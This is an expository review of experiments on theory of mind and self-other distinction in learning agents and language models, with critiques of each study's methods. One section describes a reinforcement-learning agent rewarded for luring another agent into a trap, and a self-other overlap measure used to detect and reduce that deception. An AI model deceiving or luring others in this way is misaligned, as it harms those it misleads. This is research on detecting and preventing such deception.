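After training on 40 agents, ToMnet predicted this pattern for new agents from four past episodes of each. Its predictions were also broadly correct for swaps that occurred in randomly generated mazes. The predicted reactions fell off less sharply at the edge of an agent's view than the real ones did, so ToMnet predicted slight reactions to changes the agent could not have seen. When Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on agents with viewing windows of different sizes, it inferred from an agent's past behaviour roughly how far that agent could see.

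ToMnet showed much the same pattern when it had never seen a swap during training, so it can't have simply memorised how agents behave after swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues found this the most surprising result. But ToMnet could have learned a simpler rule, that agents respond to what is near them and otherwise carry on. It could learn this without seeing swaps, because agents with small windows ignore distant objects they haven't yet come across. The rule would predict an agent's next move fairly well after a swap the agent didn't see. Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret the result more generously, as evidence that a theory of mind that includes beliefs can arise from watching competent agents.

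In a further experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to output their best estimate of where each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those estimates from behaviour alone. ToMnet correctly predicted that agents with smaller windows would more often be wrong. The training required access to the estimates, much as Oguntola and colleagues' reward required access to other agents' belief layers, and Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that such access will usually be missing outside the laboratory. The estimates came from the same memory as the agents' actions, but the agents did not use them to choose actions.

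ToMnet is not a reinforcement-learning agent. It has no position in the maze, takes no actions and receives no reward. Rabinowitz and colleagues say that it must separate its own information from the information that the agent it observes could plausibly have. In one sense it does, because it receives the true state of the maze and predicts behaviour that fits an outdated one. But nothing in that state belongs to ToMnet, and it has no beliefs or goals of its own that could interfere with its predictions. Its success therefore can't come from using itself as a model for others, and reveals little about the self-other distinction. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that future work restrict what the observer can see and put it inside an agent that has to act.

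Eight years later, *ToM2Vec* (2026) still used an observer for its Sally-Anne test. An overseer watches two players follow a fixed script in a version of Overcooked with added cupboards. ToM2Vec, which learns compact representations of its partners, scored 0.88 over 50 random seeds, compared with 0.74 for the same agent without the training. Self-Consistency, which has a language model answer several times and keeps the most common answer, also scored 0.88. If each seed counts as one pass or fail, the agent's scores with and without the training are 44 and 37 out of 50, about 1.8 standard errors apart. The agent could therefore do most of the task before the training, and the improvement might be partly due to chance.

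### Agents that model each other

*Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) objects that earlier tests give agents unequal roles, such as observer and observed, or speaker and listener. In its environment, SymmToM, every agent moves, speaks, listens and has to estimate what the others know.

Three or four agents share a grid, and each starts with some of the available pieces of information. At every step an agent moves and may say one piece aloud. All agents can see the whole grid, but they hear only speakers on neighbouring squares. Telling others something they don't know earns reward, so repeating old news is a waste of time. An agent that has collected every piece can visit its own base, where it earns a large bonus and forgets what the others told it. The bonus is

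(n − 1) × c

for n agents and c pieces, which makes 36 for four agents and twelve pieces. The forgetting keeps the game going, and it means that an agent's estimate of what others know can go out of date.

Sclar and colleagues compared MADDPG, a standard multi-agent training algorithm with no memory of earlier steps, to a version with a recurrent network and three versions that keep a table of which agent knows which piece of information. For example, if agent A says piece 3 while B is next to it, A marks B as knowing piece 3. If A hears C say piece 5 while D is next to C, A marks D as knowing piece 5. When two other agents meet out of earshot, A has to guess what they said. In one version, A assumes they said nothing. In another, it assumes they said whatever would have earned the most reward at that moment, and in the third, it uses a learned estimate.

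Two further groups of agents were used for comparison: MADDPG agents that always received the true table, and agents that followed a fixed routine written by Sclar and colleagues. In this routine, agents go to the middle of the grid, say everything they know in rotation until they have every piece, visit their base and return. The results table gives the average reward per agent over nine training runs, with the best of the three table-keeping versions in the last column.

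| Agents, grid width, pieces | Fixed routine | True table | No memory | Recurrent | Own table (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 3 | 39 | 42 | 40 | 39 | 41 |
| 3, 6, 6 | 53 | 48 | 18 | 19 | 26 |
| 3, 6, 9 | 58 | 41 | 15 | 18 | 34 |
| 3, 12, 3 | 37 | 56 | 39 | 42 | 52 |
| 3, 12, 6 | 58 | 40 | 33 | 24 | 61 |
| 3, 12, 9 | 71 | 41 | 11 | 20 | 14 |
| 4, 6, 4 | 60 | 70 | 34 | 30 | 40 |
| 4, 6, 8 | 74 | 47 | 22 | 20 | 31 |
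| 4, 6, 12 | 74 | 32 | 13 | 16 | 26 |
| 4, 12, 4 | 59 | 55 | 17 | 32 | 34 |
| 4, 12, 8 | 86 | 33 | 15 | 17 | 28 |
| 4, 12, 12 | 99 | 33 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Agents with the true table earned 127% more reward on average than the standard algorithm, and the best table-keeping version earned 42% more than the recurrent agents. Sclar and colleagues conclude that modelling what others know benefits agents greatly and that much room for improvement remains.

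The first part of this conclusion is well supported, but it is more about using knowledge about others than learning to attribute it. In the two versions that usually did best, Sclar and colleagues wrote the rules for filling in the table, and the agents learned only how to act on it. The version with a learned estimate did no better overall and did much worse in some settings.

Agents that follow the fixed routine keep track of what they know themselves but not of what anyone else knows. Even so, they beat the best learning agents without the true table in nine of the twelve settings, and with twelve pieces on the larger grid they earned about six times as much. They also beat the agents with the true table in all eight settings that had more pieces than agents. Sclar and colleagues designed SymmToM to require theory of mind, but agents can do very well in it by meeting in one place and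 talking in rotation, as long as they all follow the same routine. A low reward in SymmToM may therefore show that agents failed to find a good meeting place, rather than that they misjudged what others knew.

More specific tests might have separated these abilities. Sclar and colleagues fixed the behaviour of all agents but one and checked where that one went. In one test, the agent only had to remember what it had heard itself. On the smaller grid, the version with a learned estimate passed in 23% of trials, and all the others, including those with the true table, passed in about 0%. On the larger grid, none passed. In another test, an agent had to predict where a second agent would go given what that agent believed about a third, and every version passed in 69–76% of trials. The standard algorithm, which has no memory and no table, scored 74%, so passing this test doesn't require tracking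 beliefs. Sclar and colleagues suggest that the agents did better here because they treated the movement of another agent as feedback.

### Many versions of the food competition

An agent can often pass a single test in more than one way, so it helps to have many versions that differ in small ways. In *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (2021), Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues reviewed 21 tests that psychologists had used with children and animals, as candidates for a shared set of grid worlds. The tests include the Sally-Anne test, the mirror test and a game of hiding a penny in one hand. The paper describes only the food competition in detail and reports no results from trained agents. The researchers' grid world for that test, Standoff, followed a year later.

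Standoff draws on a second chimpanzee experiment, published by Hare and colleagues in 2001, which varied what the dominant had seen earlier instead of what it could see at the moment of choice. An experimenter hid food, and sometimes moved it, while the dominant's door was either open or closed. The dominant was uninformed if its door was closed when the food was hidden, and misinformed, like Sally, if the door was open then but closed when the food was moved. The dominant's door normally opened only after the subordinate had stepped into the middle room, so the subordinate couldn't base its choice on where the dominant went.

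Penn and Povinelli argued that animals could still pass by responding to visible cues, and designed a stricter version in three stages. The subject first learns to collect food alone, then learns to give way to a dominant that knows where everything is. In the third stage, it faces at least eight new situations that differ in what the dominant saw. Michelson and colleagues rebuilt these stages and added safeguards. For example, with n boxes, the larger treat must be worth more than n times as much as the smaller one, because otherwise always taking the smaller treat could be a good strategy. They also note that a subject could pass all the third-stage tests by marking each event as "seen" or "unseen", without keeping track of who saw it. To rule this out, one can add several opponents that saw different things and release only one of them.

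In *Standoff* (2024), Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues expanded the third stage to 296 different orders of events, which give 47,040 trials once the positions of the treats vary. The player chooses one of five boxes, and a scripted opponent, which gets there first, goes for the best treat it knows about. One of the harder trials goes as follows:

1. A large treat goes into box A while the opponent's view is blocked.
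2. A small treat goes into box D while the opponent is watching.
3. The treats swap places while the opponent's view is blocked again.

The opponent knows only about the small treat and thinks it is in box D, so it goes to D and gets the large treat by accident. The player should therefore choose the small treat in box A. A player that followed the rule "take the large treat if the opponent never saw it" would go to D and get nothing.

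Michelson and colleagues trained a recurrent image network with no special part for modelling others. When its training covered the full variety of trials, it chose the right box at least 97% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They warn that it could have memorised what to do in each situation. When they trained networks on some kinds of trial and tested them on others, the networks did well if the same choices were right in both and poorly otherwise. One would expect this if the networks had learned which box to choose in familiar situations but not how the opponent forms beliefs.

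Although the environment supports reinforcement learning, these networks were not reinforcement-learning agents either. They learned from examples labelled with the right box and never moved around the grid. Their results show that a network can extract the information needed for the right choice from the scene, but that training a standard network on a narrow set of trials doesn't produce a general solution. They don't show whether an agent learning by trial and error would do better, although it would also have to learn to navigate.

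When a network trained as a single block fails, researchers also cannot tell which step went wrong. In a later paper, *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda split the player into separate modules. One group computes what the player sees, what it believes about the treats and which box it should choose. A matching group does the same for the opponent, and its prediction of the opponent's choice feeds into the player's own decision. The player therefore has separate records of its own belief and the opponent's belief about the same fact, which a false-belief test requires.

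When all the modules followed hand-written rules, the player made no mistakes, so the division into modules is sufficient for the task. Replacing the module that tracks when the opponent's view is blocked with random output did not hurt performance in trials without an opponent, but hurt it badly in trials that included false beliefs. The researchers then replaced some of the rules with small neural networks and trained them on increasingly varied sets of trials, first without an opponent, then with a fully informed one, then with one that had missed something, and finally with every kind of opponent. The networks learned only from whether the player's final choice was right, without direct information about what the opponent believed.

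The distinction between an uninformed opponent, which has missed something, and a misinformed one, which believes something false, may matter for learning agents in general. Michelson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Quillien and Taylor-Davies, which found that agents with limited resources do better to track what others know than what they believe. Those agents also reproduced patterns of success and failure seen in primates and young children. An agent that passes the uninformed trials and fails the misinformed ones might therefore have learned a sensible way to use limited resources.

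The researchers can also test simulation theory directly, because the matching modules let them make the player use the same network for its own beliefs and for the opponent's. What the player learns about forming beliefs from its own experience then applies automatically to the opponent. Michelson and colleagues found that sharing the network was not enough for the player to reliably handle new kinds of trial.

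One likely reason is that the ordinary game only ever blocks the opponent's view of the boxes, so the player never has to form a belief after missing an event. A module trained only on the player's experience has no examples of this to learn from, and using it for the opponent doesn't supply any. Michelson and colleagues also tried a version that sometimes artificially blocks the player's own view, which gives the player the kind of first-hand experience that Penn and Povinelli's visor test relies on.

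## What trained networks represent about themselves and others

An agent that tracks a rival's beliefs and an agent that follows a simple rule can make the same choices in a test. Researchers therefore also record a trained network's internal activity while the agent plays, and try to infer facts about the agent or its partner from it.

### What a probe can and cannot show

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that the researcher trains on the recorded activity. Suppose a recurrent network carries a list of 128 numbers, h, from step to step. The researcher lets the trained agent play with many partners, some fast and some slow, and records h each time. She then looks for 128 weights w and a constant b such that

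w · h + b

is positive with fast partners and negative with slow ones. The agent itself learns nothing during this. If the formula also gives the right answer in episodes that she held back, h contains information about the partner's speed, or about something that goes with it.

The agent may still not use this information. A fast partner fills the pot sooner, so the kitchen looks different, and a network that preserves much of its input will contain traces of that difference even if they never affect the agent's choices. An untrained network with random connections could contain them too.

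An intervention on the activity would close this gap. In the middle of an episode with a fast partner, the researcher replaces h with

h′ = h − 2(w · h + b) w / |w|²

and leaves everything else as it was. This is the smallest change that reverses the probe's output, for example from +3 to −3. If the agent now treats its partner as slow, perhaps by giving it a different job, the information affects its decisions. If the agent carries on as before, the probe may have found a trace that the policy ignores. An equally large change in a random direction serves as a control, because almost any disturbance might alter what an agent does.

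*Probing for consciousness in machines* (Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to look for self-models and world models in agents that play small maps from the dungeon game NetHack. It starts from neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory that a basic form of consciousness requires a model of oneself, a model of the world, and a representation of how the two are related. The agent walks around a room of 15 by 15 squares and receives a reward of +1 for reaching a staircase and −0.001 for every step. Some rooms contain three monsters, some contain 15 invisible traps that move the agent to a random square, and one kind is dark and contains both. The probes' task was to predict the agent's column and row.

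In the first experiment, the agent had no memory but received a picture of the whole map. Linear probes were right 25–35% of the time in the dark room and only 8–9% in the room with traps, where guessing gives 6.7%. The map shows the agent's own symbol, so the early layers almost certainly contained its position. The low score probably reflects the limits of the probe, so a failed probe is poor evidence that information is missing.

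Immertreu and colleagues then gave the agent a memory and let it see only a small window around itself. They left out positions from which it could see the edge of the room, so that information about its position had to come from memory. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best probes, which were small three-layer networks. Linear probes did slightly worse.

| Room | 5 × 5 window (chance 9.1) | 3 × 3 window (chance 7.7) |
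|---|---|---|
| Empty | 37.4 | 59.7 |
| Monsters | 67.4 | 54.7 |
| Traps | 47.3 | 36.3 |
| Monsters and traps, dark | 30.4 | 30.4 |

The agent's memory clearly contains some information about where it is. The amount is harder to estimate because the chance baseline picks a row or column at random, while a trained agent doesn't visit every square equally often. If the agent usually crossed the room along the middle row, a probe that always predicted "middle row" would beat chance without using any information from the network. Always predicting the most common row or column would be a fairer baseline.

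It is also unclear whether this is a self-model, because an agent's position in a room is a fact about both the agent and the room. Immertreu and colleagues write that future research will have to separate self-models from world models, and that their results are not evidence of consciousness. They didn't probe for the monsters' positions, which would have shown whether the network stores the agent's position differently from the positions of others. As a next step, they propose changing the activity that encodes the agent's position and watching whether the agent's path changes.

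### How fast a cooking partner is

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent would come to represent a partner without being designed or rewarded to do so, unlike agents that are rewarded for predicting beliefs. They divided the work in Overcooked into two tasks, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. Each partner waits a fixed number of steps between actions, and that number depends on the task. One partner might wait one step when handling ingredients and nine when serving, while another does the reverse. The learning agent always waits two steps, and it has an extra action that sets which task its partner works on. It isn't told the partner's speed and has to judge it from what happens in the kitchen.

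The agent uses an ordinary recurrent network with 128 numbers in its memory. It earned rewards for delivered soups and, during the first 5 million of its 15 million training steps, smaller rewards for putting onions in the pot and cooking them. None of these rewards was directly for modeling the partner.

Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with two others that had the same kind of network. One had trained with a single partner, and the other had trained with the full range of partners but could not choose their tasks. The researchers recorded each agent's memory while it played with 46 different partners in five kitchens, with 20 random starting points for each pairing, for a total of 4,600 episodes per kind of agent.

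At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers. Their accuracy then rose for all three kinds of agent. It rose highest for the agent that could assign tasks and had met many partners. It stayed much lower for the agent that could not assign tasks, even lower than for the agent that had met only one partner. Meeting many partners was therefore not enough, and Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models form when an agent can influence what its partner does.

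The agents' behaviour fits this conclusion. When the learning agent could assign tasks, partners tended to spend more time on the task they were faster at. The learning agent also made more soup with new partners than either a network without memory or the agent trained with one partner. When the researchers made the learning agent faster, it settled on a policy that did not depend on who its partner was, presumably because it could do most of the work alone.

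The comparison between agents is better evidence than the probes' above-chance accuracy, because any network that observes the kitchen will encode some effects of a fast partner. But the difference between the agents has other possible explanations. An agent that assigns tasks may keep a record of its assignments, and a probe could infer the partner's speed from that record. The agent that could not assign tasks had a partner that switched tasks halfway through on a fixed schedule, so the agent could not observe the partner's speed at the second task until then.

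The test of the probes was also easy because it included no new partners. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained the probes to classify partners' speed on 16 of the 20 episodes with each partner, then tested them on the other four. Finally, they trained five agents for each kitchen and analysed only the one that earned the highest reward, so the results show that such representations can form, but not how often they do.

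In a second experiment, the partner changed in the middle of an episode. The agent trained on 600-step episodes, and half of these episodes included a switch at an unpredictable time. In the test, a partner that was fast with ingredients and slow at serving was replaced at step 300 by one that was slow with ingredients and fast at serving. In all three kitchens tested, soup production fell and then recovered as the agent moved the new partner to the other task. The agent's memory activity also shifted towards the pattern seen in ordinary episodes with the second kind of partner. Because the new partner always had the opposite strengths, the agent could have recovered simply by swapping the tasks whenever soup production fell. A switch to a partner that was slow at both tasks would have tested this, because swapping would not have helped.

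In the third experiment, agents could not see their partner. They observed only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. The partner only prepared ingredients, and it made random moves either at most 10% or at least 90% of the time. Across five kitchens, six new partners and ten random seeds, agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

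Mon-Williams and colleagues write that the blind agents developed internal representations of their partners, but they report only soup counts for these agents and no probes. The agents clearly adapted to their partners, but they might have done so by going to the pot with a bowl and fetching onions whenever the bowl stayed empty. They also could not assign tasks, so an agent can evidently benefit from learning about its partner's competence without having power over the partner. Here it could use that knowledge to decide how much of the work to do itself.

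The probes recover a partner's skill, not its beliefs. A partner's waiting time is like the speed of a dishwasher, and an agent dividing work between two machines would need the same information about them. None of the tests requires the agent to represent what the partner has seen, expects or wants. Mon-Williams and colleagues describe these representations as relatively simple.

They also did not intervene on the agents' memories. They suggest that future studies start an agent with its memory from the end of an earlier episode and see whether it adapts faster to the same partner. Giving the agent its memory of a different partner would be just as useful. If it then began by assigning the wrong task, that would show that the stored information was guiding its choice.

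### Messages about one's own state

In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied agents that need information about both themselves and a partner. At the start of each ten-step episode, each of two agents sees a private number, 0, 1 or 2, which then disappears from its input. At every step, it has to give one answer that depends on its own number and another that depends on its partner's. The correct answer about the partner is

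(s + c + t) mod 3

where s is the partner's number, c is a context value that the agent can see, t is the time step, and "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. If the partner's number is 2, the context value is 4 and the step is 3, the sum is 9 and the answer is 0. The agents can send each other one of seven tokens at each step. One of these counts as silence, and the other six have no meaning at the beginning of training.

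Wu and Xiao trained ten pairs of agents. With messages, the agents' answers about their partner's number were right 91% of the time, compared with 33% without. Each pair had its own code. When Wu and Xiao combined agents from different pairs, the messages did not help on average, and they made the answers worse in 51 of 90 combinations.

Wu and Xiao call the messages "self-referential" because they mostly carry the sender's own number, but no token means "I" or "me". A token stands for a value such as 2, and the message doesn't need to identify the sender because the listener has only one partner. Wu and Xiao expect that a word for the speaker would become useful only if several agents shared a channel that didn't identify the sender. Each message would then need one part for the sender's identity and another for its number. If a listener could correctly interpret messages in this form from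 an unfamiliar agent, the first part would work like "I". Wu and Xiao leave this experiment to future work. They also acknowledge that the task favors messages about oneself, because each agent needs its partner's number and can't see it.

Probes recovered an agent's own number from its memory with 100% accuracy at every step. Their accuracy on the partner's number was at chance at the start, before any message had arrived, and reached 99.9% by step 2. The network therefore distinguishes its own number from its partner's and gives different answers based on each. This distinction between self and other is genuine but modest, because the two records concern different facts and a false-belief test requires two records of the same fact.

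Wu and Xiao mainly wanted to know whether agents notice when their own messages go wrong. They added a feedback line that returns an agent's last message to it, with a 25% chance that noise replaces the token. They also penalized speaking, so that agents would normally stay silent once their partner had enough information. After training, they altered the feedback and measured how much this changed the probability that the agent would speak at the next step. They repeated this with agents trained with other kinds of feedback. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

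| What the feedback contained | Own token altered | Partner's token altered |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's last message | +23.1 | −0.1 |
| Nothing | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| The agent's message from another episode | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Both agents' last messages, unlabelled and in random order | +23.5 | +7.0 |

Agents trained with messages from another episode learned to ignore the feedback, so an extra input containing tokens is not enough to produce the response.

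The last row is the most relevant to self-other distinction. These agents saw two tokens with no label showing which was their own, yet they reacted more than three times as strongly when Wu and Xiao altered the agent's own token as when they altered the other one. The agents had to recognise their own token by comparing what they saw with what they had tried to send, much as a player finds her figure on a screen by comparing its movements with her key presses. All five pairs that trained in this condition reacted more strongly to a change in their own token.

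Wu and Xiao present two further results as evidence that an agent compares the feedback with the token it intended to send. I think both follow from the design. In the first, probes recovered the intended token from the network's activity with 100% accuracy, but the token actually transmitted with only 75%. The network computes its message from that activity with a single linear layer, so a linear probe should find the intended token easily. Noise is added later and leaves about 75% of tokens unchanged, which matches the probes' accuracy on transmitted tokens.

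Agents also react equally strongly whether the wrong token actually goes to the partner or only the feedback is wrong. But the sender gets the same feedback in both cases, so it can't tell them apart when it next decides whether to speak.

The sender's response to an error also helps its partner, and it depends on the situation. When Wu and Xiao forced an error at step 2, the sender's next message raised the partner's accuracy by 7.9 percentage points compared with the sender's token from another episode. An error at step 1 made the sender 36 points more likely to speak, and its message raised the partner's accuracy by 25 points. At step 3, when the partner usually knew the number already, the increases were 3 points and 1 point.

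In a further version with five pairs, an agent's number could change during the episode. In four of these pairs, the researchers could distinguish the possible responses to an error. The senders in those four almost always chose the token for their new number, rather than repeating the old token or copying the altered one.

Agents vary widely in how often they correct themselves under the ordinary noise. Of the ten original pairs, three often spoke again, five rarely did, and two hardly ever did.

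An altered message can give the receiver a false belief about the sender's number. The sender's correction may be an attempt to correct that belief, but the sender could also be following the rule "if the feedback doesn't match what I sent, send the current number". To follow that rule, the sender needs a record of its own last message but not of what the receiver believes. Wu and Xiao say that their experiments do not address whether the sender represents the receiver's belief.

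Wu and Xiao also limit what they mean by "self". Philosophers and psychologists distinguish the self that one knows about, "me", from the self that does the knowing, "I". Wu and Xiao claim only the "me" for their agents, which store, send and check information about themselves. They leave open whether any system could demonstrate the "I".

Wu and Xiao also argue that messages have an advantage over probes, because a researcher using a probe must decide in advance what to look for, while agents choose for themselves what to send. This advantage is small here because the designers left the agents little else worth sending. Wu and Xiao's interventions are more valuable because altering only the messages and feedback establishes what the agents respond to, which a probe can't do. They did not edit the agents' memories directly, so the experiments provide less evidence about which numbers in memory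 produce the response.

### Does a deceptive network separate self and other more?

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) measures how similar a network's activity is when an input concerns only the agent and when it also concerns someone else, rather than probing the activity for a particular fact. The idea comes from neuroscience, where studies of unusually altruistic people have found greater overlap between brain responses to their own and others' distress, and studies of people with psychopathic traits have found less overlap for pain. Carauleanu and colleagues therefore expected a deceptive agent to have less overlap than an honest one.

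In a reinforcement-learning experiment by Carauleanu and colleagues, a blue and a red agent move around a flat area with two landmarks, a goal and a fake. Only blue is told which is which, so red follows blue, and red gets trapped if it reaches the fake. The researchers trained one version of blue with a reward for getting red close to the fake, and this agent learned to lead red there before going to the goal. They trained the other version only to reach the goal. They call the first agent deceptive and the second honest.

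Blue's network has two layers of 64 units. Red's position is part of its input when red is nearby, and zeros take its place when red is far away. For the "self" recording, the program takes a moment when red is far away and records the activity of all 128 units. For the "other" recording, it changes the input so that red appears to be nearby and runs the network again. The overlap is minus the average squared difference between the two recordings:

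overlap = −(1/128) Σ (a_self − a_other)²

It is zero if red's presence makes no difference to the activity, and negative otherwise.

The honest agent had the higher average overlap. Using this average, Carauleanu and colleagues identified which of the two agents was deceptive with 94% accuracy when they measured 100–500 episodes, and with 100% accuracy when they measured more. The classification involved only the two baseline agents, so these figures show only that the difference between those two is easy to measure. Testing whether overlap identifies deceptive agents in general would require training many agents of both kinds and classifying agents that were not used to set the threshold.

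The overlap can also be interpreted more simply, as a measure of how strongly the network reacts to red. The "self" recording captures only how the network behaves when red is absent, not anything the agent represents about itself. The deceptive agent's reward depends on where red is, so it has to take red into account, while the honest agent can reach the goal without doing so.

Testing a third kind of agent would help separate the two interpretations. If blue were rewarded for leading red away from the trap, it would have to watch red as closely as the deceptive agent does. If this helpful agent also had low overlap, the measure would be detecting attention to others rather than deception.

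Carauleanu and colleagues then trained the deceptive agent for another 10,000 episodes. They kept its deceptive reward but added a penalty with two parts:

(difference between the "self" and "other" activity) + (difference between the new and the original movements)

The first part increases the overlap. The second is meant to preserve what the agent can do, including useful distinctions between itself and others. The researchers counted how often each agent moved towards the fake landmark while red was nearby and the goal lay in a different direction. They used a range of thresholds for both conditions. The retrained agent's behaviour was much closer to the honest agent's than to its own before retraining.

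This is more than a correlation, because the researchers changed the network's activity and the luring decreased. The luring may have decreased simply because the network has no memory and calculates its movement from the activity of its hidden units, so if that activity is the same with and without red, the movement is the same too. An agent with complete overlap could not lure red into a trap, but it also could not warn red or wait for it.

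Such an agent would also fail a false-belief test, because it could not tell a rival's view from its own. Carauleanu and colleagues recognise that many tasks require distinguishing self from other, which is why their penalty includes the second part. They did not test in this experiment whether the retrained agent could still use information about red for a harmless purpose.

### Whose prediction error is it?

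*Agent-specific learning signals for self–other distinction during mentalising* by Ereira, Dolan and Kurth-Nelson (2018) describes a more precise way to look for representations of self and other, which the researchers developed for human brains. They asked how a brain that simulates someone else's learning keeps the results separate from its own. When people learn, their brains produce prediction errors, signals of the difference between what they expected and what happened. The brain might use different patterns of activity for its own errors and for those it attributes to someone else, or it might use the same pattern for both and record separately whose error it is.

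Ereira and colleagues scanned 38 adults while they watched a series of outcomes, such as sun or rain, whose probability slowly changed. A second participant in another room played the same game with different information. The scanned participant saw a cue indicating which of three kinds of trial was coming. On "privileged" trials, only she saw the outcome, and on "shared" trials, both did. On "decoy" trials, both saw an outcome, but only she knew it was misleading. Every few trials, she had to report either her own estimate of the probability or the estimate the other person would have.

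The standard model of this kind of learning is

prediction error = outcome − belief

new belief = belief + α × prediction error

where α is the learning rate. Suppose the scanned participant puts the chance of sun at 0.5 and thinks the other person does too. A decoy trial then shows sun, which counts as 1. With α = 0.2, she should raise her estimate of the other person's belief to 0.6 and leave her own at 0.5. After a privileged trial that shows sun, she should do the reverse.

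The task resembles a long series of false-belief tests. Participants reported their own belief and the other person's equally accurately. Of 21 models fitted to the answers, the best had separate prediction errors for self and other. It did better than models in which one person's prediction errors also partly updated the other person's belief.

The scanner measured the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Ereira and colleagues found that the pattern of a prediction error reliably indicated whose error it was, which supports the first possibility. Participants with less distinct patterns were also worse at keeping the two beliefs apart in their answers. In a control task, participants tracked the false information stored by a fictional computer and imagined acting on it themselves. The patterns were significantly less distinct in this task, so the difference did not come only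 from having to maintain two estimates. Like a probe, this analysis shows that the information is present. The correlation with participants' answers suggests, but does not prove, that they also use it.

A recurrent agent could play the same game. At each step it would receive an outcome and a cue for who sees it, and it would be rewarded for accurately reporting both beliefs. This reward would train the agent to predict a belief, so the open question would be how the network keeps the two beliefs apart. The researcher could train a probe to recover the size of the agent's own errors on privileged trials, then apply it to the other player's errors on decoy trials. If the probe still worked, the network would be using a common code for errors and would have to record whose error it was in some other way. If the probe failed but a new one trained on decoy trials succeeded, the code would depend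 on whose error it was.

Because the network receives the cues as input, a probe that seems to detect whose error it is might only be decoding the cue. Shared trials avoid this problem because one cue and one outcome produce two errors. If the agent puts the chance of sun at 0.9, the other player puts it at 0.3, and the sun appears, the errors are 0.1 and 0.7. A probe can recover both errors across many such trials only if the network's activity distinguishes what the two players believed beforehand.

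A network also allows an experiment impossible with a scanner. On a privileged trial, the researcher could replace the activity pattern for the agent's own error with the pattern for the other player's error of the same size. If the network uses these patterns to decide whose belief to update, the agent should raise its estimate of the other player's belief and leave its own belief unchanged, even though only the agent saw the outcome.

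## Self and other in agents built from language models

Most of the agents described so far started from random connections and learned only from their task. A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a very large collection of human writing. Its developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, people or programs score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model becomes an agent when a program describes a situation to it in words, asks it for an action, and then describes what happened.

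The first stage complicates every test of theory of mind because human writing is full of remarks about what people believe, and many books and web pages retell the Sally-Anne story. A language model was almost certainly trained on that story, so it might get the answer right by continuing familiar text, which a grid-world agent can't do. It can also write fluently about its own thoughts because people write that way about theirs. The experiments below, like the mirror test for vision-language agents, did not train the models on the test itself.

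### Acting on who knows what

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) replaces story questions with a game in which the model has to act. The model plays A, who is on a team with B, while C and D form the other team. Players move objects around in a room with a bag, a box and a basket, and they can enter and leave. Players outside the room learn who enters and leaves but not what happens inside. At the end, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of which container. A right answer earns that player's team one point. Before that player answers, the model may ask any player what a container holds, tell any player what one holds, or pass. Asking or telling carries a half-point penalty, and players may lie.

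Suppose B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag, and B will have to say what the bag contains. B would still say "apple", so A should spend half a point to tell B about the ball. In a story question, the model would be asked what B believes, but in the game it has to work out unprompted that B's belief matters.

In the first of four tasks, which tests self-knowledge, A has to name the contents. If A saw the last object go in and stayed in the room, A should pass. If A left while others stayed behind, A's information may be out of date, so A should ask B. In the teammate-knowledge task, B has to answer, and A should inform B only if B missed a change. In the true-or-false-belief task, B always ends up outside, but half the time B's belief is still correct and telling B would waste half a point. The last task tests whether A shares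 information with its teammate but not with an opponent.

A player who always chooses the same one of the two plausible actions scores 50% on each task. Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on 26 types of scenario, presenting each type ten times. Ten people recruited from online groups about AI alignment saw each type once and did well on all four tasks.

In the first set of runs, the models had to name their action without writing out any reasoning first. The table shows the percentage scores for seven of the more capable models.

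| Model | Self-knowledge | Teammate knowledge | True or false belief | Teammate or opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 50 | 98 | 98 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 98 | 60 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 87 | 60 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 77 | 53 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 92 | 57 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 90 | 63 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 60 | 83 | 58 | 54 |

Ackerman concludes that recent models match people at modelling others but fail at modelling themselves, and that models older than GPT-5 fail at everything when they answer immediately. GPT-4o's score of 90% on teammate knowledge doesn't fit the second claim.

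The first claim depends on how one interprets the second and third columns of scores. A model can get 100% on teammate knowledge with the rule "tell B if B ended up outside the room". On the true-or-false-belief task, where B is always outside, the same rule scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.6, with 98% and 60%, comes close to this pattern, and so do most of the others. Of these seven models, only GPT-5.2-chat reliably distinguished a teammate who held a false belief from one who was only out of the room.

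The models could describe the teammate's belief much better than they could act on it. In a control experiment, Ackerman kept the scenarios but asked what B believed the container held. This is the classic Sally-Anne question, and the one their training text had best prepared them for. Six of the models averaged 99.7% correct on the false-belief cases.

### Why the self-knowledge task is harder

Five of the seven models scored exactly 50% on self-knowledge, presumably because they passed every time instead of asking. They responded to B's absence but not to their own, although the rule "ask if you ended up outside the room" would have given them 100%.

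However, the two tasks also differ in that the text describes changes B misses but omits changes A misses, because A couldn't have seen them. In A's case, a model therefore has to infer that something may have happened without being mentioned, whereas in most stories no mention of a change means there wasn't one. A fairer comparison would send both A and B out while the opponents stay inside, then ask whether B knows what is in the box. If models also failed this test, the difficulty would be with unseen events in general rather than with the self.

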